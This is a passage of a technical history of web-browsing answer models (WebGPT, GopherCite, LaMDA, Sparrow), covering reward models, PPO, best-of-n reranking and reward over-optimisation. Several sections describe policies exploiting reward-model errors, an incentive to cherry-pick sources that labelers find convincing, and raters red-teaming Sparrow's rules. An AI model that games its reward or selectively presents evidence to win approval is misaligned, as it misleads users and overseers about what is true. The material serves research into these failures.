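To compare two answers in full, a labeler rated how trustworthy their sources were, marked how well supported and relevant their claims were, compared the answers on several points, and then gave an overall verdict. The instructions ranked unsupported information as the most important consideration, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question, with coherence further down the list. For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step in only a tenth of the comparisons and could go straight to the verdict in the rest. Two labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other chose an answer.

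Training used only the overall verdict and treated "much better" the same as "better". Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. Schulman called this frustrating, because a person might spend half an hour on a comparison and contribute a single bit of information.

Labelers can use references to check that a source supports a claim, but not to find out what the model left out. A model rewarded for labelers' approval has an incentive to pick sources that they will find convincing, even if most of the evidence points the other way. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged this, and OpenAI warned in its announcement of WebGPT that citations would eventually not be enough to judge factual accuracy. The company hoped that debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim, would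 help.

### Turning choices into a score

The reward model's output replaced the labelers' judgments during further training. Nakano and colleagues built the reward model from the behaviour-cloned model by removing the last layer, which produces next-word probabilities, and training the network to output a single number instead. Its input included the question and an answer with its references, but not the search queries or the pages that the browsing model had opened without quoting.

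The score has a meaning only in comparison with another score. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the reward model's prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, a labeler would prefer each one 50% of the time. With a gap of one point, a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of two points, about 88%. Conversely, a preference of p corresponds to a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 68% preference means a gap of ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these percentages.

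Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeler's choice. Suppose two answers to the lighthouse question have scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeler prefers the first answer and 1.31 if the labeler prefers the second, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as large in the second case.

A tie counts as half a vote for each answer, so the penalty is the average of the two penalties, 0.81 in this case. The minimum is 0.69, when the scores are equal, so training on ties pulls the scores together. Nakano and colleagues used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the final reward models and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

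### Reinforcement learning over the whole session

The next stage trained the behaviour-cloned model further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version of the policy gradient that changes the policy in small steps. Once an update has raised or lowered the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by 20% of its previous value, moving it further in that direction does not improve PPO's objective.

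Each reinforcement learning episode ran from the first search to the finished answer. The reward model scored the answer at the end, and no earlier step earned a reward for quality. The browsing was thus trained through a reward on the final answer, as *Search-R1* and similar systems later did in 2025. Those systems compare the answer with a known correct one, whereas WebGPT's reward was a network's estimate of what labelers would prefer. Training therefore favored searches that led to quotes and answers people were likely to approve of, whether or not the answers were right.

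As in Nogueira and Cho's query rewriter, a value network supplied the baseline, but WebGPT's updated its prediction of the final reward as the episode went on. This helped to divide credit for the reward among the actions, though the accuracy of the division depended on the accuracy of the predictions. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the model quotes the dictionary entry that gives Varley's birthplace, the quote gets credit for the full 0.3. With WebGPT's settings, each earlier action gets 5% less of that credit than the one after it, so a search ten steps before the quote still gets about 60%.

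Raising a learned score has a danger of its own, because the reward model makes mistakes and the policy will find them. Schulman compares the results to adversarial examples, inputs that seem designed to fool a network. Nathan Lambert's course on the subject, in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. To limit such reward over-optimisation, Nakano and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty at each token:

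0.02 × log(π(t) / π₀(t))

Here π(t) is the probability that the current policy gives to token t, and π₀(t) is the probability that the behaviour-cloned model gives to it. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, using that token incurs a penalty of 0.02 × 0.69, or about 0.014 points. Using a token that has become less likely gives a small bonus. But averaged over the policy's own choices, the sum of the logarithms is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is measured in nats.

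Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. It also encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of output, which was the purpose of the entropy terms in the 2017 query rewriters. Nakano and colleagues left out the entropy term. They reasoned that it amounts to a KL penalty for moving away from a model that assigns every token the same probability, and that this is an arbitrary model to stay close to.

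The penalty was mild in practice. Nakano and colleagues stopped training the largest model when its divergence reached about 12 nats per episode, so the penalty subtracted only 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 points, while a one-point gain in the score would mean a 73% preference. Much of the protection must have come from stopping early, and they used human comparisons to choose between stopping points for this model. Later theory also suggests caution about relying on the penalty alone. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty works if large errors in the reward are rare enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme ones are more common, some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model.

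To make training more efficient, Nakano and colleagues also had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each full episode. Each answer counted as a short episode with its own score. They tried this because differences in the answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in scores than differences in browsing did, although answering took many fewer steps. A browsing session could run to 100 actions, so 16 answers per session gave far more feedback for the same amount of browsing. The change cut the number of samples needed for training by about half. But 15 of every 16 scores could only help the model learn to write from its references, not to find them.

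### Best-of-n

The reward model can also improve answers without further training the policy. In best-of-n, also called rejection sampling or reranking, the agent makes n attempts at the question, the reward model scores each answer, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The attempts differ because the policy chooses its words at random according to their probabilities. The answer selector that Buck and colleagues built in 2017 did a similar job, but it learned from known correct answers.

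Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 attempts per question. A browsing agent can try different searches across these attempts, which helps because nobody knows in advance which pages will be useful. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of finding the page needed for a good answer, the chance that at least one of 64 finds it is 96%. The reward model still has to score the good answer above the others, and making 64 attempts takes 64 times as much computing as making one.

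Each further gain also takes many more attempts. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the KL divergence between best-of-n and a single attempt as

log n − (n − 1) / n

This comes to 0.6 nats for 4 attempts, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 64. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 attempts. OpenAI's researchers had typically reached that level using reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation before real quality began to fall.

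Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. WebGPT's higher KL divergence under reinforcement learning (12 nats, against 3.2 for best-of-64) therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning improved the answers more.

OpenAI's main evaluation used models that combined behaviour cloning with best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because it added little once they were picking the best of several answers. The models therefore learned how to browse from the demonstrations, and the labelers' preferences mattered mainly when the reward model was used to select among the finished answers.

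## What WebGPT's experiments showed

The best version of WebGPT, which had 175 billion parameters and picked the best of 64 attempts at each question, slightly outperformed the people it had learned from. Nakano and colleagues also evaluated a 13-billion-parameter model with 16 attempts and a 760-million-parameter model with 4, because these combinations made good use of a given amount of compute.

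### Against the demonstrators and Reddit

Two tests used ELI5 questions that the models had not trained on. In the first, labelers compared WebGPT's answers with those the demonstrators had written using the same browser, following the procedure used to collect the reward model's training data. They preferred the best model's answer 56% of the time, with a tie counting as half. In the second, labelers preferred the best model's answer to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. The best earlier system scored 23% on this measure, but used far less compute.

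For the Reddit test, the researchers removed WebGPT's references, hired new labelers and gave them only brief instructions, so that the judgments would be closer to those of ordinary readers. But they trust the first test more, because labelers find it hard to check facts without references and may have recognized WebGPT's answers by their style. Many ELI5 questions also get only a few low-effort answers.

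The first test is also biased, because WebGPT's reward model was trained to predict what labelers prefer under those same instructions. The model was used to select one answer from 64, and the demonstrators had no such filter. Nakano and colleagues still considered the comparison fair, since the demonstrators' instructions stressed very similar criteria. They took the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates people would not normally outperform them, though they allowed that it might by being more consistent.

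### Misconceptions and trivia

TruthfulQA consists of short questions that can lead people to repeat a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because "I have no comment" counts as true, and with one of its two prompts, the largest GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT models of every size beat every GPT-3 model on both measures, but fell short of human performance.

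The comparison was slightly uneven because people graded WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were scored with an automatic metric. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% empty. Empty answers counted as true but uninformative.

Nakano and colleagues attribute the improvement to better sources, since Bing filters its results and labelers were told to favour reliable references. The model still quoted some very poor sources. When asked whether a wish made in a dream would succeed, it replied that the power of thought could make a wish come true.

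The researchers also tested the cloned model, without best-of-n, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short known answers. A separate copy of GPT-3 learned from 256 examples to extract a short answer from WebGPT's paragraph. Exact match was 69.5%, against 58.7% for a GPT-3 with the same extra training but no browsing. On questions that had no overlap with the dataset's training questions or answers, the model with browsing scored 52.4%, against 39.0% without. Copying people had therefore taught the model to find useful information without any data on human preferences.

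### Why selection beat reinforcement learning

The most important comparison for the later history is between the two ways of using the reward model. Both started from the same 175-billion-parameter cloned model. The last column shows each preference as a gap in reward-model points, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

| Comparison | Preferred | Equivalent gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
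| Best-of-64 over the demonstrators | 56% | 0.24 |
| Best-of-64 over the cloned model | 68% | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning over the cloned model | 58% | 0.32 |

If these gaps added up, the cloned model would be about 0.51 points below the demonstrators and the reinforcement learning model about 0.19 below. Labelers would then prefer the reinforcement learning model's answers to the demonstrators' only about 45% of the time. Human preferences may not add up this way, but the estimate suggests that WebGPT had to select among several sampled answers to outperform the demonstrators.

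Using both methods together was hardly better than selection alone. Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations, without running experiments to separate them.

The simplest explanation for best-of-64's advantage over reinforcement learning is that it used more compute, making 64 attempts at every question while the reinforcement learning model answered once. The researchers found reinforcement learning useful when less compute was available for each answer.

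The extra attempts are probably especially useful in browsing, because some may find the right page by luck and the reward model can score them after they are finished.

The reward model may also have been better suited to selection than to reinforcement learning. Most of its training data came from cloned models and best-of-n, so labelers had already seen and marked down the typical faults of those answers. Reinforcement learning could produce new faults that the reward model had not been trained to penalise. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found that a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons as a check, predicted human preferences well as long as they had not used reinforcement learning.

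Tuning was another difference. Reinforcement learning has many settings, and each round of training took hours, whereas best-of-n has almost nothing to adjust.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's choices less varied. This matters little for a single answer, but it makes 64 attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from. That may be partly why combining reinforcement learning with picking the best of 64 answers gave disappointing results. Another possible reason is that both methods exploited the same reward model, including its mistakes.

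Later work supports the point about variety, though in other domains and with automatic scores instead of a learned one. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in best-of-n quality at large n after reinforcement learning by training the policy directly for the best result among several attempts, as Nakano and colleagues had suggested. The number of attempts needed to cancel the benefit of reinforcement learning seems to vary greatly by task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) cites 100 to 1,000 for mathematics but estimates at least a million for writing programs that draw pictures. WebGPT's result therefore does not generalise to every kind of agent, although DeepMind's GopherCite produced a similar one a few months later.

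The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on the quality of the baseline, the cloned model. The researchers had carefully tuned that model's number of training passes and the randomness of its word choices, which alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning.

Doubling the number of demonstrations also raised the policy's score, but only by about 0.13 points, equivalent to its answers being preferred 53% of the time. At that rate, matching the 0.75 points from best-of-64 would take almost six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.8 percentage points more accurate. Doubling the number of parameters had smaller effects, raising the policy's score by roughly 0.09 points and the reward model's accuracy by roughly 0.4 percentage points.

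### Measuring over-optimisation

Finding the point at which raising a reward model's score stops improving answers would have required a great many human comparisons. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then raised the proxy's score using best-of-n or reinforcement learning and measured how the gold score changed.

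Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 attempts. Best-of-64 would already achieve a gain of 1.15. Halving β would double the peak gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 attempts, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

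The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. As the previous section noted, the two methods use KL divergence so differently that it cannot show which one has optimised harder. Gao and colleagues also compared them at equal proxy scores, where they looked more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold peak. This counts against reading WebGPT's result as proof that reinforcement learning is weaker. The unpredictability of the web and the reward model's particular training data may have mattered more.

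Two mechanisms help explain the curves. The first is noise, since the highest-scoring answer is partly selected for errors that raise its score. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Such noise slows improvement but cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a second mechanism, in which answers no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

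This second mechanism has more scope in a browsing agent. Reinforcement learning changes which searches the agent makes, while best-of-n can choose only among searches that the cloned policy would have made anyway. WebGPT's reward model received only the quotes and the final answer, so its scores could not distinguish a policy that had found the best evidence from one that had learned to look for passages that score well.

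In these experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before quality fell, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. WebGPT had 16,000 comparisons, well above that level, although human labels are noisier than the gold model's. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They used general instructions rather than web searches, but mention seeing similar-looking results with WebGPT.

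Other researchers have since reproduced the pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) did so with open models, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall with PPO. Both reduced overoptimization by combining several reward models, which are harder to exploit together than one alone.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias added the missing rule for the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under the simplest form of the rule, if comparisons were the limit,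 doubling WebGPT's 16,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 4%. Collecting more comparisons is thus an inefficient way to make a reward model safe to optimise against. DeepSeek avoided the problem in 2025 by training its reasoning model R1-Zero without a learned reward model.

### When the labelers are wrong

The gold model was right by definition, but human labelers can approve of a bad answer. Gao and colleagues list such errors as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their experiments could not measure. WebGPT's incentive to cherry-pick convincing references is an example, because even a reward model that predicted labelers' judgments perfectly would reward cherry-picking.

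Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's premises. They chose 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and asked about each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. One affirming question was why the government faked the moon landing. All three models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the larger models did so more reliably. Affirming questions seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, but 60 questions were too few to be sure, and the wording had no clear effect on whether the models endorsed or rejected a belief.

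In another small test, WebGPT answered "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers mentioned America, while only four focused on another named culture. The answer the reward model scored highest acknowledged variety only by noting that there is no typical *American* wedding, so choosing the best of 64 would not have corrected the assumption that the question was about American weddings.

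References can also make the remaining errors more harmful. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made it look more authoritative, and people tend to rely too much on automated systems. The researchers worried particularly that WebGPT could make more mistakes than a person on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The WebGPT paper described the risk from the model's web access as very low, since the model could only query Bing and follow existing links. It said developers should meet a higher burden of proof that access is safe before giving it to more capable models, even during training. It also suggested tripwire tests to help detect early if a model exploits its access.

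### Truthfulness research or a step towards more capable agents?

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton defends the project as practice for making more powerful AI do what people want. He argues that negligent falsehoods are a useful test case because the model could have avoided them. He also addresses the objection that such work encourages researchers to let AI act on the outside world. He replies that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so only severe restrictions would make a real difference, and these would hold back research. He would rather discover bad behaviour while the stakes are low, though he urges careful thought before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

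Some AI safety researchers disagreed, arguing that if a capable model needs only a little access to do harm, its access should be restricted more tightly, however inconvenient that is. They also objected that reinforcement learning on the live web rewards models for acting independently where mistakes can be permanent, and they expected WebGPT's main effect to be that more people would build such agents. Its defenders answered that most of the danger comes from making models smarter, so a weaker model with web access is a safer way to get the same usefulness. They gave more weight to the concern that an impressive demonstration would speed up the field.

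Hilton accepts that truthful models are commercially valuable and could attract investment in larger ones, but he does not consider this a major concern if researchers are careful about what they publish and deploy. The experiments do not settle the matter, because TruthfulQA measured truthfulness but the main ELI5 comparisons measured overall usefulness. Nakano and colleagues believed WebGPT also invented fewer facts than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions, but they did not test this directly because labelers had trouble spotting subtle inventions.

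## GopherCite: answers with verified quotes

GopherCite, which DeepMind published in March 2022, answers a question with a short claim and supports it with a word-for-word quote from a web page. It is a version of Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. Like WebGPT, which OpenAI had published three months earlier, it learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. But DeepMind trained it only to read and cite pages, and used Google to find them.

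*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged, apart from filters that limited some searches to Wikipedia or excluded Reddit. The software fetches up to ten pages and cuts each one down to the text around the snippet that Google displays. GopherCite then writes many candidate answers, each based on a single page, so when a reward model picks the best answer, it also picks the source. With ten pages and 64 candidates, each page gets six or seven attempts.

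GopherCite searches only once, which limits what it can answer. In the lighthouse example, nobody can look up the engineer's birthplace before finding his name. If the first search returns ten tourist pages, GopherCite cannot search again.

### A quote the model cannot invent

GopherCite writes the claim, the page title and the quote as one string:

`%<Claim>%(Document title)%[Quote from document]%`

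For the lighthouse question, a good output would be:

`%<Port Ellery, Scotland.>%(Dictionary of Engineers)%[Varley was born at Port Ellery, Scotland.]%`

The software tracks which part of the string the model is writing. The model can write anything in the claim, but for the title it has to copy the title of one of the pages. In the quote, the software sets a token's probability to zero unless the token continues a passage in one of the pages or closes the quote. Menick and colleagues call this constrained sampling.

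Suppose the model has copied "Varley was born at Port" and gives "Marden" a 70% chance of coming next, "Ellery" 20%, the end of the quote 5% and all other tokens 5%. On the page, only "Ellery" follows "Port", so the software removes "Marden" and the other tokens. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to 80% for "Ellery" and 20% for the end of the quote.

This guarantees that the quote exists, but the claim beside it could still be "Port Marden". The model writes the claim first and then a quote to go with it, and Menick and colleagues do not try to ensure that the quote reflects why the model gave that answer.

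### Raters in place of demonstrators

Menick and colleagues avoided the expense of human demonstrations by few-shot prompting, or putting a few worked examples in a model's input and letting it continue the pattern. For short factual questions, Gopher imitated handwritten examples in the claim, title and quote format. For ELI5 questions, which need longer answers, it wrote only the claim, and a program picked the most similar passage as evidence. Gopher produced tens of thousands of candidates this way, and hired raters decided which were good enough for training.

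Raters judged whether each answer was **plausible** and whether it was **supported**. A plausible answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question. A supported answer comes with enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. An answer can meet either criterion without meeting the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quote supported this claim, but the claim didn't explain why, so raters marked the answer implausible. In another case, GopherCite gave an exact date for an event in a poem, but the lyrics it quoted contained no date, so raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported.

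Because the judgments served as training data, Menick and colleagues screened the raters. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 pairs of answers that the team had already judged, and 24 agreed with the researchers often enough to qualify. The pool eventually grew to 113.

Menick and colleagues then trained Gopher on 5,151 different question-and-answer pairs whose answers raters had found both plausible and supported. They limited this supervised stage to 60 updates to preserve the variety of Gopher's output for reranking. Afterwards the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time, even without constrained sampling.

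The researchers collected ratings and retrained the model four times for short factual questions and twice more for ELI5. The main advantage of ratings over demonstrations is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The drawback is that in the first round, Gopher could learn only from answers it could already write.

### The reward model and reinforcement learning

The reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher and trained on 33,242 pairs of answers. For each pair, it predicted which answer a rater would prefer, much as WebGPT's reward model did. As an auxiliary task, it also predicted whether raters had found each answer both supported and plausible. Its training loss was the average of the errors on the two tasks. The auxiliary label adds information because an answer can win a comparison without being supported or plausible.

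About 27,400 of the pairs came from raters. A program made the other 5,817 from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. For some pairs, it turned a claim into a question beginning "Is it true that" and paired a "yes" with a "no", both with the same quote. For others, it used the same answer twice, once with its real quote and once with random sentences, so that the reward model's scores had to depend on the evidence. The researchers judged 50 of the program's pairs themselves and agreed with it on 87%.

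For reinforcement learning, Menick and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a form of the policy gradient in which a value network, the "critic", supplies the baseline. The loss to minimise was

0.1 × KL divergence from the supervised model + 0.9 × A2C loss

The KL term kept the answers varied. The software also penalised missing or malformed quotes, because the prototype of constrained sampling did not catch every error. Each episode consisted of writing one answer from pages already in the input, so the reward could not influence the search.

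### Where reinforcement learning helped

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly short factual questions, and 121 from ELI5. The table gives the percentage of answers that a majority of raters found both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals. Human annotators picked the gold answers from Wikipedia, along with the paragraph containing each one.

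| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8 ± 6.7 | 66.9 ± 7.0 |
| Gold answers | 83.5 ± 5.7 | none available |

Reranking produced the clearest result. Picking the best of 64 answers raised the supervised model's score by about 30 points on Natural Questions and 22 on ELI5, far more than chance could explain.

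When the system gave only one answer, reinforcement learning added about 10 points on each set. If the ratings of the two versions were independent, the margin of error on each difference would be 10 to 11 points, so neither gain is convincing alone. The average gain over both sets would have a margin of about 7.5 points, so it is much stronger evidence of an improvement.

The evidence is weaker on whether reinforcement learning still helps after reranking. The reinforcement learning model did worse than the supervised one on Natural Questions, by six questions out of 115, and better on ELI5, by eleven out of 121. Both differences are within the margin of error. Menick and colleagues reported the ELI5 result with 16 candidates because that number had scored best, which may inflate the result a little, though they report that the reinforcement learning model was ahead on ELI5 at every number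 of candidates they tried.

They suggest two reasons for the poorer result on Natural Questions. Training may have reduced variety, as Nakano and colleagues had also suspected, and reinforcement learning used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions. The uneven mix fits the pattern better, since a loss of variety should have hurt results on both sets. On ELI5, though, raters found a smaller share of the reinforcement learning model's answers plausible as the number of candidates grew, which may be a sign of over-optimisation.

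These scores can also vary between rounds of rating by as much as the differences in question. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) evaluated GopherCite again on 121 ELI5 questions with the same procedure and reported a score of 59%, about 8 points lower than before.

The supervised stage seems to have taught mainly the format. On ELI5, Gopher scored 42.1% with prompting alone and a program to find the evidence, compared with 36.4% for the supervised model's first answer. (The prompted version had the advantage of choosing from eight candidates.)

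Raters preferred GopherCite's best ELI5 answers to the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, compared with 69% for WebGPT. But GopherCite was probably compared with better-than-average Reddit answers, because Menick and colleagues used only questions whose top Reddit answer linked to a source.

### Saying "I don't know"

A system can also use a reward model to decide when not to answer. GopherCite returns "I don't know" if its best candidate scores below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the best answer about the lighthouse engineer scores 0.2, the user gets no answer. The operator can make the system more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining.

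When a threshold on the reward score limited GopherCite to attempting 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. The reward score identified bad answers better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

If GopherCite answers 100 questions at 80% quality, it gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it answers only 70 of them, at 90% quality, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. The threshold therefore removes 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones, which is sensible if a bad answer does much more harm than no answer. The 90% is also higher than the 83.5% for the gold answers, but the annotators answered every question, so the comparison favours GopherCite.

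Some of the demonstrations used to train WebGPT avoided the question, so the model could learn to do the same, but unlike with GopherCite, nobody could set how often it did so.

### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues tested the supervised model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using the best of 16 candidate answers to each question. Raters who saw each claim with its quote, as usual, judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible. In a separate test, raters saw the claim without the quote, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4% truthful. So at least 36.9% of the answers were supported and plausible but untrue.

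For example, GopherCite generated the claim that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, with the company's slogan as the supporting quote. It also generated the claim that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, with a quote from a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were false but accepted the quotes as support. Their instructions mentioned truth but did not cover metaphor, satire or fiction.

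Requiring quotes made the problem worse. Few people write pages explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so it is hard to find a quote that supports the true answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because articles debunk it. Other true claims are hard to support with a quote even when the facts are available. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require checking every president's occupations.

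Citation did not make the model more truthful overall. Gopher without search answered truthfully 31.0% of the time, but only 21.2% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 22.2% for GopherCite and 54% for WebGPT. The WebGPT and GopherCite teams used different raters and instructions, but part of the gap may be real, since WebGPT could look for a better page while GopherCite relied on the results of a single search.

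Menick and colleagues did not think a list of approved websites would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic. Like WebGPT, GopherCite could also cherry-pick its evidence, for example by quoting a study that other researchers had failed to replicate.

### The same signals, used differently

WebGPT and GopherCite both combined supervised training, human preferences, reinforcement learning and reranking, but they differed in what each signal taught.

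| Training step | WebGPT | GopherCite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search queries | Learned from demonstrations, then from the reward | The user's question, not learned |
| Supervised examples | 6,209 recorded human sessions | 5,151 of the model's own answers, approved by raters |
| Ratings of single answers | Collected but not used in the final training | Used to select examples and to train the reward model |
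| Comparisons for the reward model | About 16,000 | 33,242, of which a program made 5,817 |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | 7 billion parameters, for a policy of 280 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, on browsing and answering | A2C, on answering only |

The most important difference between GopherCite and WebGPT is in their supervised examples. GopherCite used a prompted model's attempts that people had approved, which works when the model already produces some good ones. Gopher could read a page and quote from it after seeing a few examples in its prompt, but WebGPT first had to learn the commands of an unfamiliar browser.

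Reranking, or choosing among many answers, improved quality more than reinforcement learning did in both WebGPT and GopherCite, although their models, reward models and tasks were different. This makes it less likely that WebGPT's result came only from poor tuning or the unpredictability of browsing.

### LaMDA copied people's queries

Google took a third approach with LaMDA, a chatbot model with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained it without reinforcement learning to check its own drafts using a search tool, a calculator and a translator.

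Crowdworkers read LaMDA's statements in conversation and looked for claims that needed checking. They typed queries into the same text-only tool that the model would use and rewrote the statements to fit what they found. This produced about 40,000 turns of dialogue for the model to imitate. In another 9,000 turns, people marked whether the model's own queries and corrections were right, which was an early form of grading individual steps. LaMDA used these labels to rank its candidates.

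In its first draft of a reply about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA wrote that she had inspired Joan Miró. This was implausible, as her first solo exhibitions came after Miró's active years. LaMDA then searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and got a snippet about her late start as an artist. It repeated the query and got the next snippet, which said that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. The final reply left out Miró and mentioned the flowers, with a link. LaMDA could continue this way until it addressed its output to the user or reached a limit, in this case four queries.

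Of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the outside world, 73.2% were attributable to known sources. LaMDA cited a web address in 65% of the cases that called for one. It still did much worse than crowdworkers with the same tools. Thoppilan and colleagues report progress only on simple factual questions. LaMDA gave users a link without a quote, so they had to find the relevant passage themselves.

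### Sparrow carried the method into conversation

In September 2022 DeepMind followed GopherCite with Sparrow, a chatbot based on Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. Sparrow wrote its own search queries, starting from a prompt with a few examples. It based its reply on a passage of up to 500 characters from Google's results and showed that passage to the user.

For most of the training data, raters chose among several replies, some with evidence and some without. Each choice therefore reflected the rater's judgment of the reply, the query behind it and the decision to search at all. Glaese and colleagues also reused 23,412 comparisons from GopherCite. Sparrow learned from these preferences alone when to show evidence, and its decisions matched the raters' about 90% of the time.

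Its queries had their own reward. When a reply in a comparison used evidence, Glaese and colleagues added shortened copies to the reward model's training data, cut off after the query or after the search result. This taught the reward model to predict from an unfinished attempt whether a rater would prefer the finished reply. During reinforcement learning, each query was a separate episode, and this prediction was its reward. WebGPT's queries, by contrast, were rewarded only through the score of the finished answer.

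Sparrow's method made it easier to assign credit to a query, but it rewarded the query before Google returned any results. A query that looked sensible would score well even if it brought back a useless page. Glaese and colleagues called this reward "myopic" and noted that they could have added the later reward for the reply.

Sparrow also had to follow 23 rules, including bans on giving financial advice and claiming to be human. Raters tried to make it break them, and a second reward model learned to predict violations. The finished system was trained with reinforcement learning and chose the best of eight replies. It broke the targeted rule in 8% of the raters' attempts.

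When the finished system gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. The supervised model reached 76% when it also picked from eight replies, so with reranking, reinforcement learning again added little to this measure. It more clearly helped the model break fewer rules.

DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a proof of concept that was not ready for release, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. Sparrow could use only one passage at a time and could not scroll through a page or follow a link. Glaese and colleagues thought multistep reasoning was the best remedy, which would also leave a record that people could inspect.

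## Prompting and copied trajectories, 2022 to 2024

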